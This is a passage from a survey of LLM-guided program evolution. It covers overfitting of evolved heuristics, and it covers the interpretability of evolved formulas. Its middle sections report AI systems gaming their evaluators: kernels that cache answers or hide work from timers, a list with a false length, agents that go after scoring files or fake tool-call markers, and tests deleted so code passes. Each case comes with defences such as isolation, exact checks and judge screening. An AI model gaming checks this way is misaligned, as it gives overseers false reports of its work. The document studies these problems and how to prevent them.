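Pelleriti and colleagues found that late in a run on a mathematical problem, a standard optimiser that tunes only a program's constants can usually match further evolution. Their full test covered 36 programs from the middle of runs, and the median program had six constants to tune.

Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, left 8 unchanged and made 6 worse. The most extreme case was a problem about placing points in a triangle. Evolution had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, and tuning a program from the same run reached 0.886.

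This isn't evidence of overfitting, because better constants produce a better object when the evaluator measures a mathematical object exactly. But the same tuning is risky when the score comes from a sample of cases, as an experiment on bin packing shows.

### Evolved rules for packing bins

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each into a bin before seeing the next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A well-known hand-made rule, Best-Fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch and a later system, EoH, evolved rules that beat it, but their developers tested them on only a few kinds of instance. (An instance is one complete packing problem.)

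Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, compared five of these evolved rules with five hand-made ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Their main measure was the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. Best-Fit came first overall and lost on only two datasets. FS1, a FunSearch rule, came second, and a rule from the EoH project came fourth. Another FunSearch rule, FSW, was the worst of the ten on every dataset.

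FSW evolved on instances whose item sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a skewed distribution that resembles those in many real scheduling problems. FS1 evolved on uniformly distributed sizes. The table compares each with Best-Fit on the kind of instance it evolved on, and FSW with Best-Fit on the whole benchmark.

| Instances | Evolved rule | Its excess bins | Best-Fit's excess bins |
|---|---|---|---|
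| Uniform sizes, set OR1 | FS1 | 5.30% | 5.81% |
| Uniform sizes, set OR4 | FS1 | 2.47% | 4.94% |
| Weibull sizes, 1,000 items | FSW | 3.66% | 4.63% |
| Weibull sizes, 10,000 items | FSW | 0.37% | 4.00% |
| All 12 benchmark datasets | FSW | 113.21% | 5.85% |

FSW has specialised to the Weibull distribution. Its excess on other instances with Weibull sizes is as little as a tenth of Best-Fit's, whereas it would do badly on them if it had merely memorised its selection cases. Outside that distribution, it uses more than twice as many bins as the theoretical minimum. More selection instances from the same distribution would reduce overfitting to the sample, but they wouldn't correct the specialisation, because a rule that exploits the distribution would still score best.

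A second experiment supports this reading. Sim and colleagues evolved 800 instances on which another rule beat FS2, a third FunSearch rule. FS2 came within 1% of the winner on 28% of them, and no other rule came that close as often on the instances it did not win. On the main benchmark, FS2 won one dataset outright but did poorly overall. The evolved instances all used the same range of item sizes as FS2's selection cases, while the benchmark datasets vary widely.

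The specialisation can be very narrow. *EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the published FunSearch rule for Weibull-distributed item sizes with different bin capacities. With 10,000 items and a capacity of 200, the rule had 1.2% excess bins, against 1.5% for Best-Fit. Raising only the capacity, to 500, increased the rule's excess to 12.1% and reduced Best-Fit's to 0.5%.

Sim and colleagues also tuned the constants in the evolved rules, using five new instances from each rule's original distribution and up to 5,000 evaluations. This tuning does seem to have caused overfitting to the sample. FS1, which has twenty constants, got worse on all four sets with uniform sizes. On OR4, its excess bins rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly above Best-Fit's figure. Rules with two to five constants hardly changed, so FS1 probably got worse because five instances were too few to determine twenty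 constants.

Whether specialisation is a fault depends on the task. A company whose bins never change and whose items always follow the same distribution might prefer FSW. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on using AI to speed up computer systems, warns about evolved solutions that hard-code their behaviour for narrow workloads. A developer who tests only one kind of problem could wrongly report a general improvement.

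### When nothing has to generalise

Many of the best-known results of LLM-driven evolution can't overfit in this way because the goal is a single mathematical object, such as a packing of circles into a square, rather than a reusable program. Georgiev and colleagues call this AlphaEvolve's search mode.

In the other mode, called generalizer mode, the program must work for every size of a problem, such as every prime number. AlphaEvolve scores the program on a range of sizes, so the program can overfit to that range. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve reproduced a complicated construction from a paper and slightly improved on it with tricks that happened to work well for small primes.

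For some constructions, the mathematicians could rule out overfitting with a proof that covers every case, which no number of tests can do. AlphaEvolve found new Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in three-dimensional spaces where each coordinate takes one of p values, with p a prime. It had tested the construction on a limited number of primes. Another AI system, Deep Think, then derived an exact formula for the size of the sets and proved it for every prime to which the construction applies. In one instance, a third system, AlphaProof, turned such a proof into one that a computer could check.

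Georgiev and colleagues also found that programs generalised better when they gave AlphaEvolve less data. They showed it its earlier best solutions only for small problem sizes, which seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas. They observed this on several problems but report no controlled comparison. A few small examples may make a simple pattern easier to see and leave less detail to copy. The finding does not contradict the counting bound, which gets worse when fewer cases determine the score, because they restricted the examples the LLM could study, not the scored cases.

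They also got better results when one run covered several related problems, such as different numbers of points and dimensions. A search method that works for one combination is then more likely to work for others. So the practical advice is to show the LLM a few simple examples but score its programs on a wide variety.

### Scoring the finalists again

The simplest way to avoid choosing a candidate that scored well by luck is to score the leading candidates again. In the AIME experiment, the researchers rescored the top 20% of scaffolds with more attempts per question, which they estimate costs half as much as scoring every scaffold that thoroughly. Independent sampling with rescoring found a scaffold that beat all the others found automatically. Better scoring therefore removed the harm from selection, but the scaffold only did about as well as a simple hand-written method that asks the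 LLM ten times and takes the majority answer.

If overfitting comes from the choice of scoring cases, a second round of scoring needs new ones. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, where agents normally submit the model with the best validation score. Choosing by test score instead raised the agents' medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, so they had often produced a better model than the one they submitted. But this figure overstates what a better selection method could gain, because choosing the highest test score also favors models that were lucky on the test.

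Held-out cases protect against overfitting only if the search can't see them. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that some systems, including EvoX, instruct their components to read the evaluator's source code, where the search can find fixed test cases and fit programs to them. Their system, EvoTrias, keeps the evaluator private and returns only whether a program is valid, its score and some summary measures. They report that giving the coding agent more access to the evaluation inflated its scores.

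### Evolving a set of heuristics

Held-out selection can't help if no single program works well everywhere. Suppose heuristic A is 4% worse than the optimum on every instance. B is 1% worse on half the instances and 9% worse on the other half, and C is the reverse. A has the best average, so ordinary selection would keep it and discard B and C. But using B and C each on the half where it does better would reduce the average gap to 1%.

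EoH-S evolves sets of this kind. In each generation, it keeps the heuristic with the best average, then repeatedly adds the one that most improves the set's best result on each instance, until it has ten. Liu and colleagues compared these sets with the ten best heuristics from each of three other systems that used the same selection instances and number of evaluations. On travelling salesperson problems with 50 cities, the best route from the EoH-S set was on average 4.0% longer than a strong solver's route, compared with 7.9% for the best competing set. With 500 cities, the figures were 11.1% and 15.7%.

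The gains were much smaller on most of the established bin-packing datasets. On one, the excess fell only from 15.3% to 15.2%. The bin-packing results also count the best of ten complete packings, which an online user can't pick because they must place each item before knowing which rule will turn out best. For route planning, the user can run all ten and keep the shortest route.

### Evolving harder test instances

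A set of heuristics can specialise only to the kinds of problem in its selection cases. Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026), in *MOSAIC*, evolve the cases as well. Their system sorts instances into a grid by features such as how the cities are spread, and keeps a specialist heuristic for each occupied cell. It then repeats three main steps:

1. Take two heuristics that do well in distant parts of the grid.
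2. Have an LLM write code that generates and alters instances, and keep those on which one heuristic beats the other by the most.
3. Add these instances to the grid and have the LLM write new heuristics, using its explanation of why each parent won.

At the end, the system uses separate validation instances to choose a small set of heuristics that complement each other.

Results on the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit, show why varied cases matter. Every system used GPT-5-nano to evolve its heuristics on problems with 100 items. The table gives each system's average shortfall from the best possible value when it could use the best of five heuristics on each instance.

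| Method | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made greedy rule | 0.259% | 0.135% |
| ReEvo | 0.302% | 0.408% |
| MCTS-AHD | 0.212% | 0.309% |
| PathWise | 0.195% | 0.266% |
| MOSAIC | 0.095% | 0.118% |

MCTS-AHD and PathWise beat the greedy rule at the problem size used during evolution but lost to it on larger problems. MOSAIC stayed ahead on larger problems, though its lead became small. When limited to three heuristics per instance, MOSAIC also lost to the greedy rule at 500 items.

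On travelling salesperson problems, MOSAIC's advantage over the best competing set grew from 9% with 50 cities, the size it had evolved on, to 22% with 200. With GPT-4o-mini, the advantage grew only from 6% to 8%.

The evolved instances account for a modest part of this success. When Gungordu and colleagues kept the original instances instead, the average gap from the optimum rose from 9.57% to 10.24%. Replacing the grid with an ordinary population raised it to 13.12%. Keeping different specialists therefore mattered more than making the instances harder, although the specialists would have less to specialise in without varied instances.

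## Do programs evolved with language models exploit their evaluators?

Programs evolved with language models do exploit their evaluators, often enough that experienced users of AlphaEvolve plan for it. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their mathematical experiments, in which the system found loopholes instead of genuine solutions. They attribute the loopholes to evaluators that relied on the judgement of a cheap, unreliable language model, and to evaluators that checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere.

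### Positive at every grid point

Suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is positive everywhere and has the lowest possible average. No valid function can have an average below zero. But the evaluator checks only the eleven points x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, and a program submits

f(x) = 0.1 − sin²(10πx)

The sine is zero at all eleven points, so f equals 0.1 there and passes. Halfway between two points, the squared sine is 1 and f is −0.9. The average is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, which beats every valid function. Multiplying the sine term by 1,000 lowers the average to −499.9, and the function still passes.

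A grid ten times finer catches this function, but not the same function with 100πx in place of 10πx. If the LLM can see the spacing, it can write a function that passes at every grid point, so a finer grid doesn't solve the problem. Random points work better here because f is negative on about 80% of the interval. But a function that is negative only on a stretch of length 0.001 still has a 37% chance of passing a check at 1,000 random points.

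A safer evaluator calculates how far the function could fall between grid points. If the slope is never steeper than L and the points are h apart, the function can drop at most Lh/2 below its value at the nearest point. A function that is at least 0.1 on the grid, with slopes no steeper than 1, therefore stays above 0.05. The slope of f reaches 31.4, so the evaluator can guarantee only that f stays above −1.47, and it rejects f. The interval arithmetic that Keijzer used against poles would also reject f, because it puts the outputs between −0.9 and 0.1.

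### A list with a false length

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, and calls reward hacking "a frequent failure pattern". AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but a program's output can still mislead the evaluator. For example, one program defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant.

Suppose the score is the number of points in a valid arrangement. The evaluator checks every pair of points in the list that the program returns, then calls the list's length method. The program can return a list of three well-placed points whose length method gives 1,000. The evaluator's code is unchanged, but code that the program supplied now does part of the calculation. The evaluator can prevent this by copying the numbers into a plain list of its own and counting the points there.

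AlphaEvolve's developers listed common exploits in a prompt for a critique agent, which examines the setup before a run. The agent caught many of them, but others still emerged during runs. One mathematician said that when a run seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating". Users got better results by starting with short runs, looking at what scored well, and correcting the setup before a long run.

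*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) describes this process for a problem about networks. The program receives a set of copies of a network, each with a different node missing, and has to rebuild the original. The evaluator initially compared networks by a quick fingerprint, which different networks can share. For example, a fingerprint based on each node's neighbours is the same for a hexagon and two separate triangles, because every node in both has two identical-looking neighbours. A program could therefore evolve to match fingerprints without rebuilding the network.

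Bérczi switched to exact comparison. The evaluator also shuffled the node labels in every copy, so that a program couldn't match them up, and used the worst score from five shuffles. AlphaEvolve still found a method that rebuilt all 896 test networks, in about an hour. Stricter scoring had left GenProg, the classical program-repair system, with no correct patches, but here the search reached a real solution.

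### Exploits that take over the archive

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve rules for what a language model should keep in a limited memory. The evaluator did not check that the number of items each program chose to keep matched the memory budget. The researchers found one exploit of this gap, added the check, corrected the affected programs and retested them.

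A similar exploit appeared in another run. The search found the best program without an exploit at iteration 1073, but had discarded it by the time a program with one ranked first at iteration 1264. The researchers had to go back and report the earlier program as their result. OpenEvolve made such exploits easier. It uses markers to show which code may change, but it didn't enforce them when the LLM submitted edits, and its default prompt didn't mention them.

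*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) audited the evaluators for five tasks. Three of the evaluators accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst run on a scheduling task, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at that level. In three runs the exploit filled the whole upper part of the archive. The arithmetic of tournament selection predicts this kind of takeover.

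Another of the five tasks was to plan cheap data transfers across a network. The evaluator calculated the cost from the network data in the submitted plan instead of the original network, so a plan could in effect set its own prices. Running the program again gave the same false cost, so the researchers could detect the exploit only by comparing the plan's network data with the original.

Exploits can also spread in ways other than selection. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that some coding agents adopt exploits from other agents' code.

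### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents that edit themselves. In each of 80 iterations, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent studies its own test logs, proposes a new feature and changes its own code. The system then tests the child on 10 tasks, and uses 50 and then 200 tasks in later stages.

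The developers also applied the system to agents that write as if they had used a tool when they hadn't. They inserted special markers into the log whenever a tool ran, so markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool call. According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), one evolved agent actually reduced the problem and scored 1.67, while another scored highly without solving it. The published code changes include a switch from text markers to a structured format, which would leave no markers for the check to detect.

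Such exploits were more frequent when the developers didn't hide the checking functions from the agents. This supports the prediction that exploitation increases with access to the evaluator, although these agents could only read its code.

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses, which are the prompts, tools and control code around a language model. Each harness had to produce code that passed its tests and resisted a known attack. As a deliberate test, they removed the protection around the scoring files. The agent immediately targeted the evaluator, and the run then reported 100% on every measure. Yu and colleagues call this "no measurement at all", because the agent could access the scorer of its own work.

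Their normal setup runs every evaluation in an isolated container with limited time and memory and no network access. The container doesn't include the solutions or the held-out tasks. Before each edit, the system saves a copy of the evaluator, the task definitions and the tests, and restores them afterwards. The agent can therefore rewrite the entire harness without permanently changing the scoring files.

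Isolation wasn't enough in a separate experiment. With all these protections in place, one variant also scored 100% for both function and security on its 30 tasks, compared with 46.7% for the original harness. Yu and colleagues inspected the code it produced and found that it wasn't secure. This variant had received the grader's raw error messages, and the system had accepted any new harness that passed at least as many functional tests as its parent. They blame the acceptance rule, which relied on the same tasks the search was optimising. The security tests probably contributed too, since code can block one known attack and remain open to others.

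They also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on these tasks. Some of its agents had built-in assumptions, taken from the tasks used for selection, about which types of fault they would meet. One assumed that every fault was the same kind of memory error in the same text-decoding code. Security rose by 20 percentage points on the tasks used for selection but did not rise on either of two sets of new tasks. This is better described as overfitting, because testing on new tasks reveals it, though Yu and colleagues call it a soft form of reward hacking.

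Self-modifying agents can also easily exploit their evaluators by deleting tests they fail. Each harness in this system contains tests of its own code, so the system rejects a new harness if any of its parent's named test conditions is missing.

### Kernels that skip the work

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and its score usually depends on how fast it produces the right output. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes several ways in which AI agents obtained false speeds:

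- Some kernels computed the answer once, during the correctness check, and stored it. If the real work takes 10 milliseconds and looking up the stored answer takes 0.01, the kernel appears a thousand times faster.
- Others ran work where the benchmark's timer didn't measure it.
- Others returned an object that did no arithmetic until the evaluator compared it with the right answer, after the timing had finished.

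The benchmark's defences include copying the inputs, so that a kernel can't recognise them by their memory address, and having a language model inspect the code. *Kernel Foundry* (2026), an evolutionary system for writing kernels, also filters out candidates that cheat.

Language models also produce these exploits without evolution. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning and found six kinds of exploit, including programs that defined a kernel but never used it. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) asked models for a single attempt, with no feedback, and still found kernels written to fit particular test values. It warns that repeated feedback on hidden tests would add new risks, because a model could adjust its output to pass them without fixing the fault. An evolutionary loop provides this feedback if the hidden tests affect the score.

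### Old gaps and new exploits

Most of these gaps also existed in classical GP, but some of the exploits would be very hard to reach by random changes.

| Gap | Classical example | Example with an LLM | Would random changes find the LLM's version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator doesn't check an important condition | A sorting program returns an empty list | A program ignores its memory budget | Quite easily |
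| The test repeats its inputs | Digital organisms stop copying when they recognise the test | A kernel stores its first answer | Only with several matching changes |
| The timer misses some of the cost | A program sleeps, using no processor time | A kernel works where the timer doesn't measure | Unlikely |
| The program can reach the scoring files | A program deletes the stored answers | An agent goes for the evaluator | Deleting a file is easy, but rewriting the scoring code is not |
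| The evaluator runs code inside the returned object | None among the cases described earlier | A list reports a false length | Very unlikely |

The false list takes several lines of code that raise the score only when all of them are present, so random mutations that add only some of them go unrewarded. An LLM can write them all in one step because it can draw on information about how Python calculates length and guess that the evaluator will check it.

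The simplest exploits don't need that knowledge. *Let the Barbarians In* describes a task in which an LLM had to spread work evenly across a model's "experts", the parts that each handle some of the input. The LLM achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the experts a weight of zero. In the same study, exploits were more frequent and subtler when the LLM could rewrite a whole file than when it could submit only limited edits. Restricting edits therefore helps, but it can also rule out useful redesigns.

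### How often it happens, and whether screening helps

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) provides the clearest figures. In its system, Vesper, a coding agent writes each program and an evaluator scores it. A second agent then reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents.

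The task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square, maximizing the sum of their radii. The table covers two runs for each setting. Unscreened runs instead used a cut-off that removed scores above 3 after the run ended.

| Model writing the programs | Could it read the run's history? | Programs flagged | Best valid score, screened | Best valid score, unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
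| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The judge, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, flagged the stronger model's programs far more often. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often it was wrong, and it may have missed tricks in programs it had written itself. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's unscreened runs never produced an impossible score, while the stronger model's reached scores of more than 10 billion.

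*Frontis-MA1* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning, and exploits were a particular problem with the smaller ones, so a stronger model won't always exploit more. A typical exploit was to shuffle the sample answer file and submit it. A weak model may cheat this crudely because it can't do the task, though stronger models can find gaps that it would miss.

Screening didn't raise the best valid score in any row of the table. It also used part of the budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. Surprisingly, the unscreened runs still found excellent packings despite exploits with enormous scores. Vesper keeps five separate populations and draws 30% of parents from the lower-ranked programs, which may have preserved valid ones. The exploits may also have appeared late. One task and two runs per setting are too few to show that screening is useless, and screening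 should matter more when a false score looks plausible.

None of these studies gives a general rate of exploitation. The 8% to 17% figures come from one model on one packing problem, and the figure of more than a third comes from the worst run on a scheduling task.

### Exact checks and formal proofs

Some false scores are easy to reject without a second model. The areas of the 26 circles can't add up to more than 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88, so a higher score must come from an error or an exploit.

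Catching small false gains requires a stricter check. If the evaluator ignores overlaps of up to 0.000001 to allow for rounding, every radius can grow by half that amount, which adds 0.000013 to the score. The scores of the best packings from Vesper's two models differ by only 0.00001, so the allowance could decide which one ranks higher. An evaluator can avoid this by storing positions and radii as fractions and comparing squared distances exactly, which removes the need for an allowance.

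When the evolved program is training code, the evaluator can't simply block it from changing the training process. *Progress over Points* (2025) evolved code for training a small language model quickly. Its evaluator inserts its own training data, validation data and error calculation when the program runs, overriding any changes the program makes to them. The best program reached the required accuracy in 172.7 seconds, compared with 176.7 seconds for the previous record.

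A formal proof checker, such as the one in the programming language Lean, goes further by checking every step of a proof that covers all possible cases. But it can't check whether the formal statement being proved is what the user wanted. For example, if the statement requires only that a sorting program's output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies it. The proof rules out overfitting because it covers every input, but it doesn't rule out this exploit. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input does. The LLM also must not be able to edit the statement, or it could make the proof easier by weakening the requirements.

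Formal proofs aren't always available either. AlphaProof could produce the Lean proof for Georgiev and colleagues only because the argument was simple enough and Lean's library already contained the necessary steps. The team had to check the proofs for their four- and five-dimensional constructions by hand.

A proof checker is also a poor guide for evolution if it only accepts or rejects. Until one candidate succeeds, they all have the same score, so selection can't favor any of them. Partial credit guides the search but also adds something new to exploit. In the network problem, Bérczi gave partial credit for the right number of connections, but kept it small enough that a closer match to the supplied copies always counted for more.

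## Are evolved formulas, policies and programs interpretable?

Most people who know some mathematics can read a short evolved formula, but they may still misjudge what it will do, and the formula may not match the process that produced the data. Evolved policies and programs are often much longer, and some researchers now use a language model to explain them.

### The model as its own explanation

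Advocates of evolved formulas usually start by comparing them with neural networks. To explain a network's decisions, researchers apply a second method, such as one that scores how much each input mattered. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, warn that these explanations may hold only for a narrow range of inputs, can mislead when inputs are correlated, and can look sensible even when the network is badly wrong. A formula avoids this problem because people can read exactly what the computer calculates.

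*Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) says that people can also inspect, debug and adapt a formula by hand. In an earlier example of overfitting, x(x + 1) + 0.01/(x − 3.5), the score doesn't reveal the fault, but a reader who knows some algebra can spot the pole and delete the second term. Finding a fault like this in a neural network would take a lucky test case, and fixing it would probably mean retraining.

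GP doesn't guarantee interpretable models. *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues, 2024) points out that GP builds models from simple operations, so the result may be understandable, but that leaving this to chance is unlikely to work.

The word "interpretable" has at least three meanings. It can mean that a person can read a formula, predict its output, or learn from it why the system behind the data works as it does. The formula sin(cos(sin(√x))) is easy to read aloud, but few people could say whether it rises or falls at x = 3. Kepler's third law predicts the length of a planet's year from its distance to the sun, but Newton's theory of gravitation later explained why the two are related.

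### How well does size measure interpretability?

Researchers discuss size more than any other measure of complexity, according to the survey by Javed and colleagues. To find out what else matters, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues ran an online survey about 1,000 randomly generated formulas for *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). Each of the 334 respondents answered eight multiple-choice questions. Half the questions asked for a formula's output, as a number or a graph. The other half asked how the output behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it is ever negative.

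For each group of similar formulas, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence. A score of 100 would mean that everyone was right and fully confident. They then fitted this equation:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × nodes − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × functions − 4.5 × longest chain

Functions are operations other than +, −, × and ÷, such as sines, roots and powers. The longest chain is the largest number of functions nested directly inside one another. The table applies the equation to two formulas of equal length.

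| Formula | Nodes | Operations | Functions | Longest chain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(x + 1) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 77.1 |
| sin(cos(sin(√x))) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 44.5 |

Adding another variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, while wrapping one more function around a chain of functions lowers it by 8.6. The equation is only a rough guide, because it explains about half of the variation in the scores and is based on just 73 groups of formulas.

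An older experiment also shows that size is an incomplete measure of interpretability, though its results differ. In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, Icke and Rosenberg (2012) showed 25 formulas to 20 people who had or were studying for graduate degrees. The participants saw each formula for ten seconds, wrote it down from memory and rated its difficulty from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult).

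| Formula | Nodes | Median difficulty | Correct copies, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(x) + log(y) − log(t) − log(x) | 11 | 0.375 | 12 |
| (t × x)/u − (y − z)/x | 11 | 0.625 | 2 |
| (log(t) × √u + (t + x) − y²)/(t × z) | 16 | 0.85 | 0 |
| t × x + u × y + z × y + x × u + t × z | 19 | 0.637 | 2 |

The first two formulas have the same length, but participants found the one with four logarithms much easier. The 2020 equation reverses this ranking, with about 55 points for the formula with logarithms and 74 for the other. The results probably conflict because the tasks differ. A repeated pattern is easy to remember and write down, but calculating logarithms in your head is hard, so a formula that is easier to read may have output that is harder to predict.

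Size is still a good first guide to how hard a formula is to interpret. In Icke and Rosenberg's experiment, size accounted for 79% of the variation in participants' difficulty ratings, and they rated every formula of up to seven nodes as easy or close to it.

Virgolin and colleagues then gave GP two goals, accuracy and a good score on their equation, and compared the results with those from GP that minimised size. They used 13 datasets, with 50 runs on each. GP with the equation tended to produce longer formulas with fewer functions. On an airfoil dataset, near the accurate end of the Pareto front, the median formula had 13 nodes instead of 5, and its error on new data was 0.519 instead of 0.586. They judged the most complex formulas from the runs with the equation to be at least as easy to interpret as those from the size-based runs, but did not test this on other people.

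### Personal preference and expert trust

People may also disagree about which formulas are clear. In the ML-PIE experiment, Virgolin and colleagues had 61 engineering students steer GP while it ran. Each student saw pairs of formulas and clicked on the one they found more interpretable. A neural network learned to estimate interpretability from these clicks, and GP optimized that estimate alongside accuracy.

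The students then compared formulas from their own runs with equally accurate ones from runs that had used size or the 2020 equation, without knowing which was which. For simple formulas, the method made no difference. For more complex formulas predicting house prices, the students preferred their own by about 20% over those from the size runs and 15% over those from the equation runs. On a credit dataset, where even the complex formulas were fairly simple, they preferred the formulas from the size runs to their own by about 7%.

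Most students seem to have had similar preferences, though a few pairs disagreed strongly. The average distance between two students' rankings of the formulas was 0.13, where 0 means identical and 1 means no more alike than chance. The average distance between a student's ranking and a ranking by size was 0.25. Personal steering also takes effort. When Nadizar and colleagues repeated the idea with a more general system and collected little feedback, participants tended to prefer the ready-made formulas to the tailored ones.

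The students in the ML-PIE experiment didn't know what the variables stood for, so they could judge only a formula's form. In the 2022 competition that de Franca and colleagues describe, the judge was an infectious disease expert. Each method produced formulas to predict the next day's COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York State, and she rated how much she trusted them from 1 to 5. The final score was the harmonic mean of accuracy, simplicity and trust, which is low if any one of the three is low.

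Expert trust is closer to what users need than a node count, but here it came from one person, and an expert may trust a formula mainly because it confirms what she already believes. *SRBench++*, by de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, later made interpretation by experts part of a benchmark.

### Many formulas fit the same data

A formula can be easy to read, easy to predict and still wrong about the mechanism. Suppose a quantity follows sin(x), but all the measurements lie between x = 0 and x = 1. The formula x − x³/6 stays within 0.0082 of sin(x) in that range, so the two would be hard to tell apart using measurements with an error of 0.01. Both formulas are easy to follow, but sin(x) describes an endless oscillation, while x − x³/6 describes a quantity that eventually falls without limit. At x = 3, sin(x) is already 0.14 and x − x³/6 is −1.5.

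Correlated inputs cause the same problem within the range of the data. If x₂ were twice x₁ in every measurement, the formulas y = 2x₁ and y = x₂ would fit equally well. Someone who wanted to change y would need to know which formula was right, and neither fit nor simplicity would help much in choosing between them. Evolved programs, such as the AlphaEvolve models of players in a repeated game, have this problem too.

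High accuracy is weak evidence that a formula is the true law. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022) adds irrelevant variables to its datasets and counts the formulas that use one of them yet still reach an R² above 0.999. In the same study, 23 volunteers, all with doctorates or studying for them, judged formulas for problems whose true equation was known. Their judgements agreed better with edit distance, which measures how much of a formula must change to match the true one, than with R². The correlation with edit distance was only −0.42, so edit distance is a partial substitute for human judgement.

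Researchers can calculate edit distance only when they already know the true equation. On a new problem, they need another way to distinguish rival formulas, such as taking measurements where the formulas disagree. Readable formulas make those places easier to find. For the two formulas above, a single measurement near x = 3 would be enough to tell them apart.

### Control rules as formulas

A policy can be a formula too. Suppose the task is to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. GP builds expression trees whose leaves are measurements, such as the pole's angle and how fast it is turning. A positive output pushes the cart right and a negative one pushes it left. The fitness function runs each tree in a simulator and measures how long the pole stays up. One candidate might be

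angle + 0.5 × turning speed

If the pole leans 0.10 radians to the right but is swinging back at 0.30 radians per second, the output is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05. The cart moves left, which slows the swing. The rule has only five nodes, so a person can check it by hand. By comparison, a small neural network with four inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output has 4,545 adjustable numbers.

Small rules are less suited to tasks with many inputs, because a formula that combined thousands of pixels would be neither small nor readable. Nadizar and colleagues note that interpretable models usually struggle with raw data of this kind. They describe how Leonardo Custode and Giovanni Iacca evolve several simple models together, so that some extract understandable features from the raw data for others to use.

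Real scheduling problems also lead to long rules. In *EvoSpeak*, Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) evolved rules for a simulated factory with ten machines, where new jobs keep arriving. One rule chooses a machine for each operation, and another chooses which waiting operation a machine does next. The rules combine 13 measurements, such as queue length and time until the due date, in trees up to eight levels deep, which can have hundreds of nodes.

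EvoSpeak has ChatGPT study existing good rules and write new ones for GP to start from. On 30 factory simulations not used for selection, the evolved rules did significantly better than those from ordinary GP in three of six scenarios and about equally well in the others. In one busy factory, average weighted lateness fell from 570 to 559. Xu and colleagues write that evolved rules often rival neural methods, but they tested EvoSpeak only against GP, so their results don't show how much performance is lost by using a readable rule.

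### Do the rules hold up when conditions change?

The factory rules still performed well when the goal changed. Xu and colleagues evolved rules to minimise a weighted combination of two measures of delay, then tested them with different weights. Ordinary GP rules evolved with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 were tested with the weights reversed, and were at most 1.5% worse than rules evolved for the reversed weights. The same was true in the other direction. But the new simulations used the same kind of factory, so this doesn't test a change in the environment.

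Policies written by language models as ordinary code can fail such a test. FunSearch's bin-packing rules are policies, since each one takes an item and the open bins as input and chooses a bin. The rules are short, but one that beat the hand-made rule Best-Fit did far worse than Best-Fit when only the bin capacity changed.

Best-Fit puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. A reader can see why this should work for bins of any size, because it leaves the large gaps free for large items. But a reader can follow each line of an evolved rule without seeing why the rule should work in other cases. A rule that exploits an error in its simulator can be as short and clear as one that doesn't.

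Several other evolved policies from 2025 and 2026 are ordinary code, including rules for what a language model should keep in a limited memory. Code has an advantage over a neural network because people can test the policy on cases they choose and change it one line at a time. They still have to test it in other settings to learn whether it will work there.

### AlphaEvolve's programs and the objects they find

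In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a single mathematical object. Georgiev and colleagues say these programs are not easy to interpret. Each new program starts from the best object found so far and searches for a better one. The result often comes from a chain of specialised programs, some that search broadly and some that make fine adjustments, so someone who read only the last program would learn little about how the object was found.

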